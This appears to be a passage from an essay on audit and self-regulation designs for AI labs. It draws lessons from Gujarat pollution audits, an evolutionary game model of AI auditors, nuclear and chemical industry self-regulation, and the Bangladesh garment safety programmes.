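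The board's targeting was still far from perfect. Duflo and colleagues found that it had poor information on pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could supply that information, so they complement inspections. An AI regulator with few technical staff would similarly have to choose between examining every model equally often and concentrating on the most worrying ones. The Gujarat result supports concentrating, although J-PAL points out that discretion also lets officials pursue personal goals, and a captured regulator could use it to avoid examining a favoured lab.

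### When an audit changes a firm's choice

An audit deters a firm only if the expected penalty outweighs the gain from cutting corners. Skipping a safety measure saves its cost, c. In a race it also brings an advantage, w, such as the extra profit from releasing a model before a rival does. If an auditor detects the violation with probability p, and detection leads to a penalty F, the firm does better by complying when

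pF > c + w.

With c = 10, w = 15 and F = 50 (again invented), the firm complies if p, the chance of detection, exceeds 10/50, or 0.2, when there is no race. In a race, p must exceed 25/50, or 0.5. An auditor who detects 60% of violations creates an expected penalty of 30, which is enough to deter the firm in both cases. One who detects 10% creates an expected penalty of 5, which is too little even without a race. At 10% detection, a government would have to raise the penalty above 250 to deter a racing firm.

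In Gujarat, the reform raised the probability of detection (p) but left the penalty (F) unchanged. It helped at the dirtiest plants, which already faced large penalties, and did little at slightly dirty plants, which faced almost none. The experiment is therefore good evidence that information changes behaviour when it can lead to serious penalties. These included loss of water or electricity, which about 10% of the plants had experienced at least once in the year before the study. A lab that expects no consequences from a bad audit is like the slightly dirty plants, where the reform had little effect.

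### Auditors in an AI race

So far p has been fixed, but auditors decide how hard to look. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models that decision with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. A government requires every company to use an auditor and sets the auditors' pay, but it cannot tell in advance which auditors are good. A good auditor detects 60% of unsafe companies but earns 1 less than a bad one, who detects none. Companies can see how much their auditor has invested. They choose to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when they face a good auditor. Over time, companies and auditors copy their more successful peers.

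An unsafe company develops AI faster than a safe one but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If it is 1.5 times as fast, two unsafe companies do worse than two safe ones when the chance of disaster is above one third, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. But a safe company usually loses the race to an unsafe one, so without effective audits companies settle on safety only when the chance of disaster is above about 78%. Good auditors can help between these two thresholds, where companies race even though they would be better off if they were all safe.

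The result depends on how the government pays them. It could offer a bounty of 1.2 for catching an unsafe company. Or it could pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if it later discovers that the auditor missed unsafe conduct, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. An auditor's average earnings are then:

| How companies behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: bad auditor | Vigilant: good auditor | Vigilant: bad auditor |
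|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, being a good auditor is never profitable. A larger bounty could attract good auditors while companies were unsafe, but once the companies responded by behaving well, the auditors would have no violations to catch and would stop investing. The companies would then go back to cutting safety. Bova and colleagues find that spending more on bounties does not reduce the risk, and that combining bounties with vigilant incentives weakens those incentives. They add that bounties tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations.

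Vigilant incentives work when companies respond to the quality of the audit. A good auditor then earns 0.2 and a bad one nothing, so more auditors invest in good audits and more companies act safely. If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, good auditors lose money and stop investing. Once companies are always safe, bad auditors also keep their payment and earn more than good ones, so audit quality falls and unsafe conduct can return.

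Gujarat's accuracy bonus avoided the problem with bounties because auditors earned it for matching the repeat check, whether the plant was clean or dirty. Both designs need someone to check the auditors. The colleges did this in Gujarat, and in the model the government must monitor AI incidents well enough to find what auditors missed.

Bova and colleagues also compare private auditors with a government regulator that detects the same 60% of unsafe companies. The regulator removes all unsafe conduct in the range where companies race against their own interests. Outside that range, it slows companies in many cases where the gains from speed outweigh the risk, whereas private auditors mostly stop investing. But this comparison assumes that a disaster harms only the company that causes it. If the harm to others is large, for example 20% of society's benefit from getting AI sooner, they no longer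 consider excessive regulation an important concern. Many AI harms do fall on outsiders, which weakens the model's case for private auditors over a regulator.

Another limit is that paying auditors has a weaker effect in the model with about 10 AI companies than with 50, and only a handful of labs train the most capable models. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) acknowledge in an earlier version of *Both eyes open* that large companies may plan ahead, whereas the model assumes they copy their peers.

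Later work has extended this approach. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues concluded in 2024 that effective AI regulation depends on discerning users, and Buscemi and colleagues have studied how language models behave as players in such games. *The Two Genie Game* (2026) models the adoption of audit-based governance and its effects on welfare. Many of its results are formally proved in Lean, a computer proof checker. These proofs establish what follows from the model's assumptions, but experiments like the one in Gujarat are needed to test whether labs and auditors behave as assumed.

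### Pollution has a meter and AI risk does not

An engineering college can sample a wastewater pipe and get a number that others can check, but no instrument measures the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon. Apollo Research, which itself audits AI models, warns in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* that audits can create false confidence, that developers may tailor systems to pass them, and that behavioural tests cannot guarantee safety.

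Poor measurement weakens deterrence because auditors miss more violations, which lowers p, and wrongly flag some safe labs. If an audit flags a safe lab with probability q, the lab faces an expected penalty of qF even when it complies, so complying is worthwhile only if (p − q)F exceeds c + w. In the earlier example, an auditor who detected 60% of violations could deter a racing firm. If the same auditor also flagged 20% of safe firms, (p − q)F would fall to 0.4 × 50 = 20, below the 25 required, and the firm would cut corners.

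The objection does much less to justify letting labs choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat's auditors filed false readings even though they had instruments and standard methods. The conflict of interest is probably worse where measurement is uncertain, because a lenient auditor can pass off a favourable finding as a matter of judgement. Independence rules in AI audit laws and Anthropic's proposal for assigning evaluators to labs both address this conflict.

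Part of an AI audit can be repeated, much like a pollution reading. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests, confirm that the lab tested the version it released, or check who has access to the model's files. It is much harder to check whether the tests cover the right dangers, because two honest evaluators could agree and both be wrong.

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examines audits in nine settings, including aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where risks were uncertain, claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive. For AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle security, company procedures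 and tests that need only a model's outputs. Under this arrangement, a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. The paper did not measure how well each system worked, so its comparison is better evidence of what other industries do than of what AI labs need.

A government would also want to know its auditors' detection rate. Bova and colleagues suggest in their 2023 version that it could estimate the rate from the reliability of audits of existing systems, but they worry that the answer might come too late. Duflo and colleagues mention another method, which the economist Rahman proposed in 2012, where a monitor's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could plant a known flaw in a copy of a model and count how many auditors find it. This would expose auditors who barely look, but it would measure their skill only at finding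 the kinds of flaw that the regulator knows how to plant.

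## Safety programmes run by industry: nuclear power and chemicals

Two American industries tried to police themselves, unlike the factories in Gujarat, which a government board punished for breaking pollution limits. Each industry did so after a disaster at one company had damaged trust in all its companies. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Both relied on a self-regulatory body, which an industry funds and largely runs to set and enforce rules for its members. FINRA plays this role for American brokers, and AI labs plan a joint body of their own. The public had no vote in either programme, so the two cases show how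 much companies will do for safety without a public vote.

### Why companies police their rivals

INPO's founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," meaning that an accident at one nuclear plant would harm every company licensed to run one. Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, which takes its title from the remark, describes self-regulation in nuclear power as a surprising success.

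Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how an accident at one chemical company affected the others. They tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. An average accident injured three or four workers. Before Bhopal, it cut the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the programme began.

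Companies that are hurt by one another's accidents have a reason to want their rivals policed, but no single company has a reason to do the policing alone. Suppose a safety measure costs a company 10 and lowers its chance of a major accident by one percentage point (the numbers are invented). An accident would cost that company 600 and each of its 20 rivals 50. The company would gain only 6 on average from the measure, so it won't pay for it. Each rival would gain 0.5, which brings the industry's total gain to 16, more than the measure costs. If inspecting the company and pressing it to act costs 2, no single rival will do it, but if all 20 split the cost, each pays 0.1 for a gain of 0.5.

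As with the shared testing method described earlier, the companies still ignore harm to the public. They can also protect themselves without making anything safer. If a publicity campaign persuaded outsiders to stop blaming the whole industry for one company's accident, each rival would avoid the loss of 50 and no longer have its reason to police the others.

### How INPO works

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough, and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Inspection teams from the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant and rate it confidentially. According to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's audit office, GAO, INPO visited plants about every 17 months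 and measured them against standards above the legal minimum. INPO set the objectives and let companies decide how to meet them. It also analysed mishaps and circulated the lessons, so that a faulty valve at one plant could prompt checks at the others.

INPO has no legal power over its members, so it relies partly on embarrassment. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at a yearly conference where chief executives see a ranking of performers from best to worst. Those near the bottom have to face the other chief executives, whose businesses they are endangering.

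Insurance adds a financial motive for safety. INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement electricity. An insurer that knows which plants worry the inspectors can charge their owners more or insist on repairs. In 1991 the insurers that covered the utilities' liability to others did not receive the evaluations.

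The heaviest penalties come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses and inspects plants, fines companies and can shut a plant down. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown its own assessment to the NRC, which could then inspect for itself, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In the earlier condition for deterrence, pF > c + w, INPO's inspections raise the chance of detection, p, and the NRC supplies most of the penalty, F.

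A regulator can only serve as a backstop if it stays independent of the body it backs up, and the NRC's record here is mixed. In 1981 it sent special teams to examine the management of ten plants. It then cut these inspections to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar ones. The teams had also served as a check on INPO, so the cut reduced oversight of both INPO and the plants. The NRC still carried out about 6,000 other inspections a year, and in 1991 GAO found no evidence that it was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own. But *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the campaign group POGO, quotes an NRC official complaining in 1987 that the agency had "left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

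### Did reactors become safer?

American reactors became more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the early 2000s the average was below one. Over the same period, output rose from under 60% of capacity to about 90%.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. According to INPO, every company licensed to run or build a US nuclear plant has been a member throughout, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, refuelling took less time, and owners closed some of the weakest plants. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' own staff most of the credit and names several other industry organisations that helped.

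Competition is another possible cause. When INPO began, regulators set most utilities' prices to let them recover their costs, so utilities had little reason to compete. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers, which sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. She found that the sold reactors became safer and generated more electricity.

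*Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), a shorter account of the research, explains that managers in a competitive market gain by avoiding safety incidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. At $40 per megawatt-hour, an unplanned shutdown costs its owner $960,000 a day in lost sales, which the owner can no longer pass on to customers through regulated prices.

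The improvement itself is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). What matters most for AI is that neither side found that competition had made reactors less safe. But INPO and the NRC oversaw every reactor in the comparison, so the result does not show what competition would do without them.

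AI labs also have different incentives from reactor owners. A reactor's owner loses income when a problem shuts down the plant, so much of what makes a reactor safer also makes it more profitable. A lab, by contrast, gets its model to customers sooner if it skips a safety test. Some failures would later lose the lab customers, but a model that helps someone plan an attack can keep earning money.

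### What secrecy costs

INPO's officials argue that its evaluations have to stay confidential. According to GAO, they expected plant staff to be less candid if outsiders could read the results. They also feared that companies would become defensive and aim for the legal minimum, because a public report that a plant had missed a standard of excellence would make the plant look dangerous.

The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued the NRC in 1984 for copies of INPO's reports on events at plants. INPO joined the case on the NRC's side. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), a federal district court in Washington ruled that the reports could stay secret because the NRC would work less well if it could not keep its promise of confidentiality. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the appeals court set a broader rule that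 an agency may withhold any commercial or financial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not customarily release. A regulator that relied on volunteered safety reports could therefore learn much that the public would not.

GAO found that INPO's warnings to its members sometimes replaced the NRC's public notices about problems that might affect several plants. The NRC issued about 90 of these notices a year at that time, and over two years it dropped about 12 because INPO had already sent a warning. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff planned a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, then abandoned it when INPO sent its members a report on the same fault. As a result, the public didn't know that the fault might be widespread. The NRC dropped about one notice in 16, and much of the underlying information was public anyway, because companies had to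 report events at their plants to the NRC. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whatever INPO had done.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a far more serious failure. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressurised coolant. The corrosion had been spreading for years while INPO's teams repeatedly visited the plant and the NRC's own inspectors monitored it.

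Secrecy may have contributed, because outside engineers could not read INPO's evaluations and question them. But the NRC could read them, and in 2001 it had already warned plants of this type to look for cracks near the spot where the corrosion appeared. It considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of that year, then let the plant run until the following February. A plant can keep up its output by postponing an inspection, so high output is weak evidence of safety.

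The NRC had earlier warning of problems at Davis-Besse. In 1979 it identified a weakness in the system that supplied the plant with cooling water and recommended a third backup pump, but it gave the company time to study alternatives. In the mid-1980s, while the plant still lacked the pump, equipment failures and operators' mistakes disabled the system. A special NRC team had inspected the plant in 1984 but missed the danger because it examined how the plant was managed rather than the state of the equipment. The NRC replaced those inspections with detailed examinations of particular safety systems, including the hardware.

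### Responsible Care before outside checks

The chemical industry adopted its safety programme, Responsible Care, mainly to restore its reputation. According to King and Lenox, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to improve its reputation alone. The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, therefore made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

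The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices for areas such as preventing pollution, protecting workers and preparing local communities for emergencies. The codes told companies what to do without setting the results they had to achieve. For instance, members had to keep reducing waste and releases, but each chose its own target, and a company could meet the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

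King and Lenox tested whether this gentle approach worked. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members. They took the emissions that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

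Members polluted more than comparable non-members from the start, perhaps because companies with more to hide gained more from the programme's reputation. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, and members' emissions fell too, but members improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members sped up after 1990, while members kept to roughly their earlier pace. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but this test relied on the few companies that joined late or left early. They therefore put more weight on finding no benefit than on finding harm.

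Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier. The companies that chose to join may also have differed from the others in ways the data do not record. A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), addressed this second problem. It covered 3,278 plants over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, and also concluded that membership made pollution worse.

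The results for accidents are more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. Both results make sense if companies act mainly on losses they bear themselves. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, but an explosion injures a company's own workers, stops production and lowers its share price, so a member has good reason to use what it learns from others about preventing one.

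Responsible Care did protect the industry's reputation. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. Barnett and King found that accidents at members' plants did less damage to other companies' share prices once the programme existed. Non-members benefited as much as members. Shareholders across the industry were better off, but pollution fell no faster near members' plants than near non-members' plants. Because one company's accident now hurt the others less, companies also had less reason to police one another.

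Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members also benefited privately, receiving fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Other types of inspection kept their overall chance of a visit about the same, but officials were to some extent treating the programme as a substitute for their own work when they should have been backing it up.

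### Adding outside auditors

The association tried to make the programme more credible. It introduced voluntary peer reviews in 1996 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). From 2005 it required independent, accredited firms to audit each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Members had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

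Two studies compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, both covering 1996 to 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

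In Gujarat, by contrast, better audits led the dirtiest factories to clean up. The results most likely differed because the Gujarat auditors measured pollution, while those under Responsible Care checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress. A company could pass that check with high emissions. The NRC's team had made much the same mistake at Davis-Besse when it studied the management and missed the state of the equipment. An audit of an AI lab would share this weakness if it confirmed only that the lab had a risk policy and a committee to apply it.

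The consequences also differed. In Gujarat, a factory could lose its electricity because of an honest report. Members of Responsible Care who broke the codes risked expulsion from the association, but it had never expelled anyone for doing so.

Changes in the law may also have hidden some of the programme's effect. Government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to Vidovic and colleagues. By the time the auditors arrived, non-members had to do most of the same things as members, so the two groups could differ less.

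### Why the two programmes differed

Companies in both industries suffered for one another's accidents, but nuclear companies had more to lose and fewer ways to limit the damage. This helps explain why INPO seems to have done better than the chemical industry's programme. After Three Mile Island, regulators approved no new plants for about thirty years. Advertising could soften the public's view of chemicals, but it could not get a utility a licence from regulators.

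Having few members also helped INPO. It now has 22, including every company that runs a US plant, so a careless operator cannot save money by staying out. Most chemical companies, by contrast, stayed outside Responsible Care. In a small group, each company also has a larger share of the industry's reputation to protect, and chief executives who meet every year can remember who was at the bottom of the list. Companies whose prices were regulated could share safety knowledge without losing customers to each other. AI labs are also few, but they compete far harder, and a lab might hope to win the customers of a rival that had an accident.

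Neither industry body had much power to punish its members. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, often limits the penalties that members of a trade association can impose on each other. INPO got around this by reporting failing members to an insurer and, in rare cases, to a regulator that could close a plant. The chemical industry also had a regulator with serious powers, but Responsible Care had no comparable way of reporting a failing member to it. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. Regulators, independent certifiers, campaign groups or the press could fill this role.

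The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, a presidential commission on the 2010 spill, heard evidence from INPO's leaders. Its *Safety is not proprietary* also called for both kinds of control, with the oil industry transforming its safety culture and the government providing more effective oversight. Still, nuclear power and chemicals differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The case for a strong regulator rests on a plausible mechanism and one apparent success, and there is no nuclear industry that tried self-regulation alone to compare it with.

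INPO's record shows that companies can build and pay for a serious shared programme without giving the public a vote in it. The public still had some influence. Opponents of a plant could contest its operating licence before a board of judges, although in 1991 the NRC's staff knew of no case in which a problem covered by an INPO report had come up there. Elected representatives had more effect. In April 1990 a congressional subcommittee complained that the NRC had allowed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire to run at full power without reviewing certain INPO reports. That August, the NRC began requiring its inspectors to read every INPO evaluation of their plant and check that the company had disclosed any serious safety problem. The public influenced the companies through the regulator, and fear of that regulator helped keep the companies cooperating.

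New companies may test how long this lasts. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that only one of the nine firms in a US Department of Energy pilot programme for new types of reactor has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. A start-up has little reputation to lose and may see the older companies' standards as a burden. A safety programme founded by today's largest AI labs would have the same difficulty recruiting newer developers unless a regulator, an insurer or major customers made membership worth having.

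## Garment factories in Bangladesh: one programme with union votes, one without

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 workers. The building was permitted only for commercial use, but illegal construction had made room for garment factories. Western clothing companies bought from thousands of factories in Bangladesh without owning them, and the disaster put these buyers under pressure to act together. European buyers and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Several American retailers refused to sign and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead.

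Both programmes, the Accord and the Alliance, inspected factories, required repairs and cut off business with factories that failed to make them. The Accord gave unions as many votes as companies, while companies led the Alliance. Comparing the two can help show what outside votes add, which the nuclear and chemical programmes could not show.

### Votes and binding arbitration

The Accord began with 40 brands, two global unions and eight Bangladeshi unions, and 220 brands had signed by July 2015, according to *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history by International Accord, the organisation that now runs it. By 2018 it covered 1,600 factories with over 2 million workers, according to *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* by IndustriALL, one of the two global unions.

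The Bangladesh Accord's founding text, *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), set up a steering committee with up to three seats for unions and three for companies. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, supplied a neutral chair. If the committee could not agree, it decided by majority, so either side could win with the chair's vote. This gave unions a strong voice, but only a few people exercised it, so a company that wanted a favour from the committee had few people to win over.

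The agreement limited the committee's control over inspections to guard against such favours. The chief inspector had to be independent of companies, unions and factories, and the committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports. Managers and workers' representatives received each report within two weeks of the inspection, and the public received it within about six weeks.

The agreement also let unions enforce the brands' promises. If a union believed that a brand was still buying from a factory that refused to install fire doors, it could take the dispute to the committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to an arbitrator, whose ruling was final and could be enforced by a court in the brand's home country. Binding arbitration stops a company from ignoring its promises, but it doesn't give the other side a say in what the company promises.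 Accord brands had signed up for five years, whereas Anthropic could drop its voluntary commitment to pause.

For the first two of those years, brands also had to keep buying at least as much as before from their main suppliers, provided the business was commercially viable and the factories met the programme's requirements. This made it harder for brands to avoid the cost of safer factories by moving orders to another country.

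The Alliance had 29 members, including Walmart, Target and Gap, and covered 600 to 700 factories with 1.21 million workers. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, reports that American retailers had refused to sign the Accord because it included unions and an arbitration clause. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, Gap had helped draft an earlier binding agreement in 2011 but then declined to sign it. These companies evidently expected the unions' rights to be a burden to them.

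Alliance members made their own five-year commitment, under an independent chair, and published annual progress reports. If a factory failed to comply, all 29 members had to stop buying from it. Workers could call a helpline, which received about 6,000 calls a month according to PBS's *5 years after the world's largest garment factory collapse*, but they had no vote on how the programme ran. The Worker Rights Consortium, which was a witness to the Accord and therefore not a neutral party, argues in *Questions and Answers on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* (2019) that no such programme can work unless workers' representatives share in decisions and can enforce the agreement.

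### Which programme repaired more?

By April 2018, factories in the Accord had fixed about 84% of the problems that inspectors found, compared with 90% in the Alliance, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*. The Alliance had also cut off 168 factories, while the much larger Accord had cut off only 96. When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, its final report said that 93% of repairs were complete and 428 factories had finished their original repair plans, according to Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete*. On these figures, the Alliance, which had no union votes, did slightly better than the Accord and was stricter.

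The figures are less comparable than they look, partly because a programme's average repair rate rises when it cuts off a bad factory. In an invented example, 80 factories have each fixed 95% of their problems and another 20 have each fixed half, for an average of 86%. If the programme drops those 20, its repair rate rises to 95%, although nobody has repaired anything and the workers in the dropped factories may be no safer. The Alliance cut off roughly a fifth of its factories, so this effect could account for much of its lead. Meanwhile, new factories kept joining the Accord with their repairs still to do (Anner 2018, *Binding Power*).

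Counting every problem equally also hides which ones remain. In 2018, 60% of Accord factories had yet to finish installing a proper fire detection and prevention system. About a third lacked a plan for managing the weight on their floors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Why All Companies Sourcing Apparel from Bangladesh Should Join the 2018 Accord*. In a university thesis written near the end of the first Accord, Hepburn found that about half the structural problems were still unsolved, many more than two years past their deadlines. A factory could therefore have a high repair rate and still be at risk of collapse. A count of an AI lab's completed safety tests would have the same weakness if the lab put off the hardest ones.

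### Two programmes that were never separate

Companies chose their programme partly because of the rights that this comparison is meant to test, which could bias the result in either direction. Brands willing to face arbitration may have cared more about safety to begin with, which would make the Accord look better. But the Alliance could look better because it included the world's two largest retailers, and a factory has more reason to obey a customer that buys much of its output.

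The programmes also affected each other. They coordinated their work, and a factory could supply members of both. If an Accord inspector ordered a new fire door at such a factory, the repair would improve the Alliance's figures too. Both sets of companies faced public pressure, and the Alliance may have copied some of the Accord's rules. The Accord protected from the start workers who refused to enter an unsafe building, and the Alliance added a similar right in April 2014 (Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, *Members Agreement Amendment 1*, 2014). The Alliance therefore shows what companies do without union votes when a rival programme has them, and they might have done less without that rival.

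The government inspected the factories outside both programmes, and these did far worse. Devex reports that only 14% of the 754 factories still in the government's programme had fixed more than half of their problems by February 2018. They probably differed in size and wealth from the Accord and Alliance factories, but the gap is so wide that the threat of losing Western orders very likely explains part of it. Anner credits the Accord's binding obligations with much of the large improvement in building safety. The Alliance's similar results suggest that buyers could produce much of that improvement without giving unions a vote, at least for five years and under intense scrutiny.

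The equivalent in the AI industry would be large customers promising public representatives that they would stop buying from any lab that failed an inspection. That threat would be harder to carry out because a clothing brand could choose among thousands of factories, while a business that wants one of the best AI models has only a few suppliers.

### Buyers gave the orders and factories paid

Accord brands paid to run the programme in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. They also had to agree commercial terms that made repairs affordable for their suppliers, which they could do through loans, joint investments, help in finding outside money or direct payment.

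The Alliance offered $100 million in loans, according to International Business Times UK. In 2015 each programme also put $250,000 into a scheme by the IFC, the arm of the World Bank that lends to private companies, to help local banks lend to factories for repairs (IFC, 2015). A loan helps an owner who is short of cash, but the owner still has to repay it.

*The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) reports that, in practice, factories paid for most of the repairs themselves. Buyers demanded the repairs while pushing for lower prices. Some owners raised their workers' production targets to make up the cost, and others went out of business.

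The Accord's voting rules help to explain this. Brands and unions had seats on the steering committee, but factory owners could sit only on an advisory board. Brands and unions could therefore agree on repairs that the owners would mostly pay for. A repair might cost 100 and be worth 30 to the brands, 50 to the workers and nothing to the owner. If the owner paid, brands and unions would both vote for it, even though it cost more than its total value of 80. Most of the repairs after Rana Plaza were probably worth far more than they cost, but under the same rules brands and unions would also have approved some that were not worth the cost.

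The Accord's voters could leave much of the cost of safety to others, so they had less reason to limit spending than the poorer ratepayers in English towns, who had to help pay for sewers. If labs and public representatives wrote a safety standard together, they might also leave much of the cost to smaller developers or business customers, unless those groups had a say too.

### Did workers pay through their wages?

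Factory owners could have passed the cost on by paying workers less. Bossavie and colleagues found signs of this in their 2020 working paper, which estimated that women's wages rose at first but were at least 20% lower three years after the collapse than they would otherwise have been. The published version, *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023), instead estimates that wages rose by about 10% and that working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations.

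The two versions used the same national labour surveys, from 2003 to 2016, but compared garment workers with different groups. The earlier version used workers in other industries whose wages and conditions had followed a similar path before the collapse. In the later version, Bossavie and colleagues measured how much more conditions had changed for garment workers than for other workers in the four districts that produced most of the exports. They then subtracted the same difference for the rest of the country, where foreign buyers mattered less. This removes changes that affected the whole garment industry or everyone in the export districts. The published estimate is better, but the reversal shows how much the wage result depends on the comparison.

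The wage rise does not prove that the repairs cost workers nothing, because the government raised the minimum wage in the same year. *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector* (Nagashima, 2024), a summary of the published study, reports that the minimum for the least skilled garment workers rose from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month. The measure of working conditions covered sick leave, maternity leave, written contracts, injuries, hazards and harassment, so it provides little evidence about whether buildings were sound. It also reflects the combined effect of everything that followed the collapse, including the Accord, the Alliance and buyers' reluctance to use small subcontractors.

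### An experiment with safety committees

A randomised trial did test a weaker form of workers' voice. In 2013 Bangladesh passed a law requiring every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. These committees assess risks and make recommendations, but management appoints the president and decides whether to act, so workers gained only a right to be consulted. Factory owners resisted even that, because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining, and few complied.

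The Alliance decided to enforce the law on its suppliers, and Boudreau worked with it to randomise which factories went first. She studied 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers in 2017 and 2018. The Alliance started its programme at 41 of them and left the other 43 until after the study. It trained four committee members at each factory for two days, then monitored the committee closely for six months. A factory that repeatedly failed to show progress could eventually lose all 29 buyers.

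Boudreau's team visited each factory three times. They surveyed workers and managers, checked documents and, on the later visits, inspected the production floor. Four factories dropped out, three of them because the Alliance suspended them for making too little progress on building repairs.

Within about five months, 56% of the committees in the programme had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. Compliance with the law improved by 0.22 standard deviations and a combined measure of safety by about 0.16. Workers were more likely to wear protective equipment and to use machines with proper guards. Visits to factory clinics fell by about 15%, though only 62 factories had usable records. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, mostly minor ones, probably because workers became more willing to report them. Wages and employment did not change noticeably, and productivity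 showed no sign of harm.

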